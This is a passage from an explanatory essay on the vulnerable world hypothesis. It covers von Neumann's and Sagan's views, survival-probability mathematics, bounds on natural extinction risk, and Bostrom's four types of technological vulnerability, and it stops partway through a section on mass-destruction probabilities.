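# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Timing of Dangerous Technologies

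## How technology came to be seen as a threat to survival

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that there is some technology that would by default destroy the civilization that discovers it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a black one, which represents such a technology. The hypothesis is part of wider work by philosophers, economists and natural scientists on whether technological progress makes human survival more or less likely and what governments could do about dangerous inventions. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence.

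People have feared particular inventions for centuries. The broader worry that technological progress itself might end civilization took its modern form after 1945, when nuclear weapons became a concrete example of the danger.

### Von Neumann on the size of the earth

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to describe the country in 1980. According to The Free Press, most expected a fabulous future. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) was more pessimistic in *Can we survive technology?*. He had contributed to the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

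Von Neumann's argument starts with the industrial revolution, which gave people more energy, better means of control and faster communication. He thought people had mostly used these to do larger things over larger areas, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits set the pace of most activity. The world could absorb the strains of new technology as long as industry had new territory to spread into and political units kept growing to match. He called this room for expansion a safety factor. By the 1940s it was running out, because the earth's size limits how far any operation can expand.

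He saw the limit first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons then took away the time for defence as well, because a minor advance in weapon design might decide a war before the other side could respond. He expected that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan Island would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

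Von Neumann argued that useful techniques are themselves dangerous, even if no one makes a mistake or invents something specially destructive. One of his examples was climate control. Spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over polar ice could melt it and change the local climate, at a cost comparable to that of building a railway system, and a country could use the same knowledge to turn climate into a weapon. He expected such interventions within a few decades and thought that energy might be free by then. Both forecasts were wrong about the date, but his argument requires only that helpful and harmful techniques be closely related, as nuclear fission had already shown they were.

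He concluded from this closeness that banning dangerous technologies would not work, and he gave three reasons. First, the sciences are so entangled that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would stop the harmful parts. Military secrecy, the closest anyone had come to separating harmful work from the rest, lasted perhaps half a decade. Second, a ban would have to cover the whole world, because each country could gain by breaking it, and a world authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made it necessary. Third, restraint ran against the spirit of the industrial age, and he could not imagine people accepting it before a disaster. The enforcement argument is the hardest to answer, although it applies mainly to techniques with military value.

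He recommended only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought abolishing war would be better than abolishing technology, but the revulsion against war after the First World War had lasted less than twenty years, and he doubted that practical fear alone would do better. He was hopeful mainly because humans had come through similar tests before.

### Sagan's time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) thought that the danger might end. He imagined that on many planets life appears, then intelligence, then science, which brings the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations limit what they allow themselves to do and pass safely through what he called the time of perils, while others perish. The phrase now refers to a period of high risk that ends in either catastrophe or lasting safety.

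Sagan argued that humanity had entered such a period partly by pointing to how long the dangers of earlier technologies had gone unnoticed. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists did not discover that CFCs attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but on Sagan's account nobody understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. In both cases, roughly four decades passed before people understood what the invention could do. Sagan inferred that newer technologies probably carry dangers that nobody has noticed yet. A handful of cases cannot establish how common such delays are. If they are common, however, careful choice at the time of invention is of limited use, because the dangers are not yet known.

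The CFC case also counts a little against von Neumann. A worldwide ban on production was taking effect fifteen years after the discovery. But CFCs had little military value, so a country that broke the ban stood to gain much less than one that secretly kept a weapon.

Besides limits, Sagan proposed settling other planets. He noted that a species becomes able to leave its planet at about the same time as it becomes able to destroy itself, and that a single disaster would be unlikely to kill everyone if people lived on several worlds. He also considered giving up technology, but rejected it. Hunting and gathering could feed a few tens of millions of people at most. A society that returned to simple farming would need something like an authoritarian theocracy to suppress new knowledge, and envy and competition would eventually bring the old techniques back. In the meantime, people would have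 no defence against an asteroid. Settling other planets is a weaker safeguard than he suggested, since it protects only against catastrophes confined to one planet.

### The mathematics of survival

Whether the danger ends matters more than one might expect, and a few definitions make it easier to see why.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. The *hazard rate*, written δ, is the probability of such a catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the *cumulative risk*, which is a sum and can be larger than 1. The *probability of survival*, S, is what the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, compute from it:

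$$S = \exp\left(-\int \delta \, dt\right)$$

The exponential appears because humanity must survive every year of a century to survive the whole century, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. When each of those chances is slightly below 1, their product is very close to e raised to minus the sum of the yearly risks.

If the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and stays there for 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Since e to the power of −0.1 is about 0.905, humanity has about a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving the century. This is slightly better than 90 per cent because a catastrophe can happen only once, so the risk in year 60 applies only if humanity survived the first 59 years. At the same rate, the chance of survival falls to about 37 per cent over 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 over 10,000 years.

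If the hazard rate stays above some fixed level, however low, catastrophe will eventually happen. Von Neumann's long sequence of correct decisions would therefore end in a wrong one if the yearly chance of error never shrank. Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough that the cumulative hazard stays finite. If the rate is 0.1 per cent a year for one century and halves with every century that follows, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. Humanity then has about an 82 per cent chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

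A time of perils is a period when the hazard rate δ is high, followed by a decline of this kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that anyone who believes the hazard rate is high today can hope for a long future only if the danger is temporary. They also concede, following the philosopher David Thorstad, that writers have mostly asserted that the danger is temporary without much defence.

### Natural and human-made risk

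The formula does not give the value of δ. For natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, one could list each danger and add up the probabilities, but the list might be incomplete. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead took humanity's survival as known and used the survival formula to work out which extinction rates could plausibly have allowed it.

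*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate had been one in 14,000 a year for all that time, the cumulative risk would have been about 14, and the chance of lasting this long about one in a million. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten. Longer records make high rates harder still to believe:

| Record of survival | Annual rate that leaves a one-in-ten chance of lasting so long | Annual rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
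|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, dated from an older Moroccan fossil, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The tightest of these figures, a natural rate below one in 870,000 a year, is quoted by Trammell and Aschenbrenner and is also the least secure. It uses the one-in-ten standard, which is the chance of the record given that rate, not the chance that the rate is that high. It also relies on the survival of a genus, which lasts as long as any one of its species does. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals in general is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 a year, which is above this bound. The looser bounds are safer and still very low.

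Only a species that has survived can date its own fossils, which could bias estimates of extinction risk based on humanity's long past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias by supposing that a species must first reach a stage at which it can study its own history, and that how long this takes is partly a matter of luck. In a very dangerous world, most of the few species that reached this stage would have done so early and would look back on a short past, so humanity's long past is still evidence of a lower risk. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the bounds on this risk by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes severe only if the time needed is almost fixed at close to 200,000 years, with practically no chance of reaching the stage early. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early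 as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

None of this applies to new technologies. The method works only for hazards that were present throughout the record, at their present strength or greater, and nuclear weapons have existed for only the last 81 years. At the one-in-ten standard, surviving those 81 years rules out only hazard rates above about 2.8 per cent a year. A rate of 1 per cent a year would give humanity a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, yet the chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026 at that rate would have been about 44 per cent. For a technology invented last year, the record provides almost no evidence. Von Neumann's hope that the species would survive because it had survived before has the same weakness.

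The bounds still help with hazards that are partly natural. Someone who thinks a naturally emerging disease has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of ending humanity has to explain how modern conditions, such as mass travel, multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the tightest bound.

There is little direct evidence on human-made risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction through nuclear winter, a severe cooling caused by smoke blocking sunlight. Even with the lower of Kennedy's odds, the chance of extinction that year would be one in 3,000, more than four times the bound of one in 14,000 on natural risk. This is more an illustration than an estimate, because Kennedy was guessing, the one in a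 thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was unusually dangerous. Their conclusion that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones seems right, but it doesn't establish how large those risks are.

Dangerous technologies have no long record from which to estimate their risks, so people who study them have to rely much more on argument. They ask what a discovery could do, whether people can avoid making it, and how its timing changes the risk. Von Neumann doubted that people could hold back from dangerous discoveries, while Sagan thought that some civilizations make them and survive. A delay can give people time to prepare, but it can also prolong a period in which the hazard rate is high. Its effect therefore depends partly on whether the danger builds up year by year or comes with the introduction of the technology.

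## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types of vulnerability

Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the worst case, an invention so dangerous that a civilization organized like today's could not survive having it.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing, and a black ball by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, mostly white and none black. They cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

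The definition covers only inventions that destroy their own inventors. European ships and weapons devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but they do not qualify because the Europeans survived. The nearest examples are local collapses that the Easter Islanders and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde may have brought on themselves by cutting down their forests.

Bostrom says that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful technology policy. He is probably right about the policy, but the luck is harder to establish, because if the urn holds no black balls, nobody needed luck to avoid one. He credits luck mainly because nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

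### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

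Bostrom asks what would have happened if the laws of physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and if Szilard had realized this on his walk.

The hypothetical Szilard would first try to keep his discovery secret. Other physicists were likely to have the same idea, so he would have to persuade them to stop publishing. Few would agree without a reason, but giving the reason would spread the knowledge. The real Szilard did ask colleagues to withhold work on fission, with some success, but several refused because they wanted their papers in journals or thought openness sacred. Even complete silence among his friends would only delay the discovery by others, because advances in physics would eventually bring the idea within reach of any inventive science student.

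Szilard would then go to the government, as he did in reality when he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. The United States eventually responded by building the bomb, but in the imagined history it would ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The government could not explain the ban without giving away the secret. It would have to close university physics departments, and the physicists it expelled would spend their time guessing why. Some would guess correctly and tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret in protest.

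A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If 500 physicists know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it (figures chosen for illustration), the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Even if every American kept quiet, scientists abroad would still make the discovery themselves.

As a last resort, governments could confiscate the bomb's ingredients, and they might find the political will to do so after a few cities had been destroyed. They could not eliminate metal, because civilization depends on it. They could ban glass and seize batteries, but broken glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. In the more optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and the threat of summary execution. In the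 pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Survivors would pass the knowledge down, or later physicists would rediscover it, so the danger would return once people could again make sheet glass and generate electricity.

The story depends on three assumptions: one insight is enough to make the bomb, the materials are everywhere, and there is no defence. There was little defence against the actual bomb, but its materials were scarce, which gave governments something to control. Whether any undiscovered technology meets all three conditions is an empirical question that a thought experiment cannot answer. Bostrom can fairly make the narrower claim that nobody in 1933 knew how hard a bomb would be to make, and that the usual methods of control would have failed if it had been easy.

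### What the hypothesis states

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more precise version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

The *semi-anarchic default condition* is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

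1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it practically impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
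3. **Diverse motivations.** There are many actors, both people and states, with the usual human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest. A few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

International relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders, and these failures would matter far more if a murderer could destroy a city.

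In the definition of a black ball, *by default* means "if the world stays in this condition". A world with much stronger policing or governance might therefore draw a black ball and survive.

The phrase *a set of capabilities* covers technologies that are dangerous only in combination. It also covers technologies that make each other safe. If a cheap defence already exists when a weapon arrives, the combined set may not make devastation likely. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

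The phrase *at some point* in the hypothesis doesn't specify a date. A century without a black ball would be some evidence against the hypothesis, but could not refute it while there were still technologies to discover.

Bostrom attaches no number to *extremely likely*, but the phrase excludes technologies that merely add some danger. He counts the real atomic bomb as a grey ball, although he cites one estimate that the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 per cent.

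*Sufficiently exits* is the least precise phrase in the hypothesis. The world can leave the semi-anarchic default condition by degrees, and how far it would have to go depends on the danger. If "sufficiently" meant only "far enough to prevent devastation", the hypothesis would nearly reduce to the claim that civilization will perish unless it does enough to survive. Bostrom avoids this in his informal statement by specifying an extraordinary and historically unprecedented degree of preventive policing, global governance, or both. That is a substantive claim, and someone could reject it by arguing that defensive technology or modest regulation will always be enough.

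### Why the threshold is below extinction

Bostrom defines *civilizational devastation* as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The economic threshold also exceeds any recorded downturn, since world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

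Bostrom also mentions a version of the hypothesis that uses extinction as the threshold. He chose a lower one because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he argues that a danger short of extinction could be. Even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions, and people who value national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

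The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. It also means that evidence for the hypothesis is not necessarily evidence of existential risk, because a civilization that lost 15 per cent of its people could recover. The low upper bounds on the rate of natural extinction don't apply at this threshold, because an eruption or pandemic could kill a billion people without coming close to causing extinction. Bostrom accepts that the case for ranking technological dangers above natural ones is less clear here.

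### Type-1: easy mass destruction

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each with its own example:

| Type and example | Who acts | Why | What makes the harm civilization-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals and small groups | Hatred, nihilism, extortion, delusion, curiosity | So many people have the means that some are bound to use them |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states | Fear of attack, or gain | Each actor can cause a devastating amount of harm |
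| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | A great many ordinary people and firms | Money and convenience | Small harms add up |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | People who take normal care | They expect the benefits to exceed the costs | The technology has a hidden and enormous side effect |

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the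 work would be just as hard, but one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, hundreds of people could each destroy a city without coordinating, though one person would struggle to carry bombs to hundreds of cities unnoticed. Bostrom argues that if a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population will contain many who do. The first attack would also give others the idea. The definition leaves open the empirical questions of how large the apocalyptic residual is and how many of its members could carry out an attack. Some groups have certainly had the intention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

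### Type-2a: a safe first strike

Type-2 vulnerabilities need nobody with unusual motives. In Type-2a, powerful actors can cause civilization-devastating harm and have incentives to do it.

Bostrom's example changes a few facts about the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines mattered most, because hardly anyone thought an attacker could find and sink them all at once. The other methods had drawbacks. Keeping bombers constantly airborne was expensive and made accidents more likely. A large number of hardened missile silos could protect one side's ability to retaliate but also threaten the other with a first strike.

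Suppose instead that submarines had been easy to track, that each nuclear explosion had destroyed other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and that neither side could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would have suffered fairly little damage, or would have expected to, since war planners largely ignored nuclear winter.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fear alone could then start a war. Suppose a leader counts suffering a first strike as a loss of 100, launching one as a loss of 10, and peace as no loss. If the other side will attack with probability *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so attacking is the smaller loss once *p* is above 10 per cent. Each leader knows the other can make the same calculation, which pushes *p* up. Submarines that can survive a first strike raise the loss from attacking first to nearly 100 as well, so attacking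 is worthwhile only if the other side is almost certain to attack.

The weapons are equally destructive in both cases and the leaders have the same motives, but their incentives differ. Technology could also give leaders a reason to attack for gain, for instance by making land and raw materials valuable enough to be worth conquering. Some scholars think the declining profits of conquest have helped keep the peace.

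This example is closer to reality than easy nuclear weapons. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States could locate Soviet submarines individually. Better sensors, data processing and drones may now be making retaliation less secure, especially for states with small arsenals.

### Type-2b: many small harms

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation that no single actor could cause.

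Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. Carbon dioxide could have warmed the planet several times more strongly than it does, so that people faced a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. Warming might have done little visible harm at first, before temperatures rose abruptly. He adds that warming might threaten civilization only if people also had no way to cool the planet artificially.

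Bostrom points out a problem with his example of a climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide. The air of the Cambrian period, more than 480 million years ago, contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as today's, so complex life might never have evolved if the climate had been that sensitive. He therefore suggests replacing carbon dioxide in the example with an industrial chemical that hardly occurs in nature, such as a CFC, because the evolution of complex life would not be evidence that a gas new to the atmosphere was safe. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to the ozone layer, and industry might have found far more uses for them before a delayed effect on the climate appeared.

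The incentives must be common for this type of harm to occur. If only one person in a million drove, cars would not warm the planet. But the incentives need not be strong. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of them, judging partly by how little most people give to global charity. He acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, because people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to help others.

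### Type-0: accidents nobody foresees

Bostrom adds a Type-0 vulnerability for technologies whose hidden risks make unintended devastation the usual result of discovering them. He introduces it with two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons, in only one of which the physicists' calculations were correct.

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely.

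Accounts differ on how sure the physicists could be before Trinity, the first test, in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition. But in the 1991 interview at the core of Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea nonsense and said he had been completely certain. After the test, a magazine reported that Compton had put the odds of ignition at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that the magazine's writer had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all.

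Bethe was right about the atmosphere. But he also told Horgan that in 1942 the group had thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, very easily, and later found it very difficult. They had misjudged a closely related reaction, although their error was to think fusion easier than it was.

The second episode is Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. According to Bostrom, they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 did too. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

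The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the designers simply overlooked lithium-7. In a comment under *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013), he explains that they had already planned to test it as a fuel and were unsure how well it would burn. If so, they had considered the possibility but given it too little weight. Planners made a similar mistake about the fallout. Many believed that a large test on a coral reef in 1952 had produced very little fallout, but the wind had carried it out over the open sea, where nobody was measuring. A danger can therefore stay hidden even when experts have thought about it, and an earlier test can falsely reassure them.

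Bostrom considers it lucky that the physicists made their mistake about Bravo and not about Trinity. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how close the danger was. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield, and a best estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. People checking for a catastrophe can instead test whether it would happen even under pessimistic assumptions. Teller and two colleagues did this in a report on atmospheric ignition in 1946, the year after Trinity. They found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it, but they still called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They had estimated the chance of fusion from the size of the nuclei, and as Wiescher and Langanke recount, experiments in the 1950s showed that the true chance was smaller.

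Even a fatal mistake at Trinity might have fit Type-2a better than Type-0. Bostrom imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion would ignite the air. Suppose the physicists had calculated a 1 per cent chance of this and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. The disaster would still have been an accident, since nobody wanted it, but the decision to risk it would have come from rivalry. That makes it a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the devastating harm is a risk imposed on everyone else. Bostrom thinks that a race to build superintelligent machines could force a leading developer to make the same choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

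If the actors would agree to stop once they could coordinate, the problem is a coordination failure. In a Type-0 vulnerability, they would go ahead even with a way to coordinate, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms, so a treaty between them would not help.

Bostrom's purer example of Type-0 is a high-energy physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this and found the chance negligible. If it did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in their analysis rather than extraordinary bad luck. Bostrom sees a partial coordination problem even here, since countries compete for scientific prestige and may build more accelerators than their citizens would choose. Pure cases of Type-0 may therefore be rare, although competition and honest error can easily occur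 together.

### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the easy nukes scenario, it begins when someone discovers the simple method. It ends when people can afford technology that prevents nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when civilization loses the ability to produce such explosions. Losing the skill to make bombs might not be enough, because finished bombs could outlast the factories. If no defence is possible and technology never regresses, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

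*Stabilization* means that the world order has changed enough to keep the dangerous technology from causing a catastrophe, even though the technology still exists and there may be no defence against it. Unlike a closed vulnerability, a stabilized one needs continued effort, because it could become deadly again if the policing or the global institutions broke down.

Whether a vulnerability meets the definition also depends on how long it lasts, because Bostrom gives no period within which devastation must be extremely likely. Suppose a technology creates a steady 1 per cent annual chance of devastation. If a defence arrives after ten years, the total chance is about 10 per cent, and few people would call the technology a black ball. Without a defence, the total chance passes 99 per cent within five centuries. With no time limit, any permanent danger that does not shrink eventually meets the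 definition. Bostrom's examples suggest that he mostly has faster disasters in mind, but specifying a period would make the definition clearer.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. In principle, people could restrict technology, change motives, strengthen policing or build global governance. Bostrom thinks his argument counts in favour of stronger policing and governance, but he doesn't say whether they would be desirable overall.

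He also concedes that the urn is an imperfect metaphor. In its simple form, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so nobody could choose to draw the safer balls first. To allow for differential technological development, the attempt to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, he gives the balls textures that offer some clue to their colours. He ties some of them together with strings because one discovery often brings others with it. He makes the urn a tube because some inventions have to come before others; no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes, for example. Finally, he has a crowd of people reaching in at once, hoping for money and fame, instead of a single careful hand.

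These repairs leave a larger problem, which is that the urn metaphor makes disaster look more predetermined than the hypothesis does. A ball in an urn has a fixed colour, but by Bostrom's own definitions the colour of a technology depends on the world it arrives in. An easily made pathogen could be a black ball in a world without vaccines and a grey one in a world that can produce and distribute them within days. Earlier draws can therefore change the colours of the balls still in the urn, for better or worse.

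## How likely a civilization-destroying discovery is

Bostrom gives no probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis. Civilization has survived thousands of years of invention, but this is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, partly because very few of those inventions could have destroyed anything larger than a town.

### The record of past inventions

Suppose that a fixed share *q* of all inventions are black balls and that each draw is independent of the others. The chance of drawing *n* harmless balls in a row is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If we reject any value of *q* that gives such a run less than a one-in-ten chance, *n* harmless draws rule out values above about 2.3/*n*. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending open inquiry and rapid progress, takes one black ball for every 500 million white ones as a reasonable upper limit. Supporting that limit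 by counting would require about 1.15 billion harmless inventions.

Even a share that small would not be very reassuring, because a single black ball would make the hypothesis true. If one ball in 500 million is black, a civilization that draws another billion has an 86 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A count in the billions also has to include trivial inventions, such as improved door hinges. If only ten inventions so far have been powerful enough to have had any chance of devastating the world, their harmless record rules out only shares above about 21 per cent among inventions of that kind. Because inventions become more powerful as science advances, those already drawn are also not a random sample of what remains in the urn. The essay accepts that statistics cannot settle the question until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty.

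Only civilizations that survive can look back on their record of inventions. Suppose 1,000 civilizations set out towards the present level of technology, and all of them reach it in a safe universe but only 100 do in a dangerous one. In either universe, historians in the surviving civilizations will find no fatal invention in their past. On one view, this clean record is not evidence for either universe, because anyone able to look back was certain to see it. On another, the survival of any particular civilization favours the safe universe by ten to one, because it had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving in the dangerous one. Philosophers still disagree about which calculation is right.

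Their disagreement matters much more for extinction than for Bostrom's lower threshold. If an invention killed 15 per cent of the world's people, there would still be nearly as many observers, and they would remember the disaster. The absence of any technological disaster on that scale is therefore ordinary evidence against the view that existing inventions make such disasters common.

Some people extend the survival argument from human history to nature. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen considers ice-nine, a fictional form of ice from a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. If such a substance could form easily, it would presumably have formed by chance during the billions of years that Earth has had oceans, and we would not be here. Nielsen finds this reasonable up to a point, but water molecules can be arranged in so many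 ways that chance would have explored only a tiny fraction of them in that time, whereas someone who understood water deeply could go straight to the dangerous ones. Nature's record is therefore poor evidence about things that arise only by design, such as mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, with each grain sealed in a thin inert crust. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once their chemists had learned to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, anyone could set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would feed itself and spread. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry works, the inhabitants could not have predicted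 the danger from their history, which would have been free of such disasters until they learned enough to destroy themselves.

### How lucky the nuclear age was

Nuclear weapons are the closest humanity has come to a civilization-destroying discovery, and scholars disagree about how close they came to causing a catastrophe. Bostrom cites Carl Lundgren, who in 2013 used a set of near misses to estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Kennedy's odds for the Cuban Missile Crisis are consistent with that estimate. Bostrom also names two prominent scholars of international security, Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who disagree and hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

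A list of near misses cannot show how likely war was, because that depends on how likely each incident was to escalate. If there were ten incidents and each had a 7 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten was about 48 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, it was about 95 per cent. Nobody can observe these probabilities, so when an officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, people can interpret it as either a lucky escape or a safeguard working as intended.

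The years without nuclear war give the optimists some support. Someone in 1945 might have thought a risk of 2 per cent a year and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year equally likely. The chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 19 per cent at the higher rate and 92 per cent at the lower one. The record therefore favours the lower rate by a little under five to one, and that person should now be about 83 per cent confident in it. That is a real shift, but it leaves a 17 per cent chance that the risk has been 2 per cent a year, which is not negligible.

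The nuclear record is mainly evidence about Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which a few powerful actors have reasons to strike. If Waltz and Mueller are right, governments usually hold back when a war could ruin them, which is somewhat reassuring about the next weapon that only governments can build. It is much less reassuring about a weapon that a graduate student could build, because members of the apocalyptic residual are by definition willing to accept ruin.

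### When many people have the means

Suppose that *N* people are able to attempt an act of mass destruction, and that each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*) to the power of *N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

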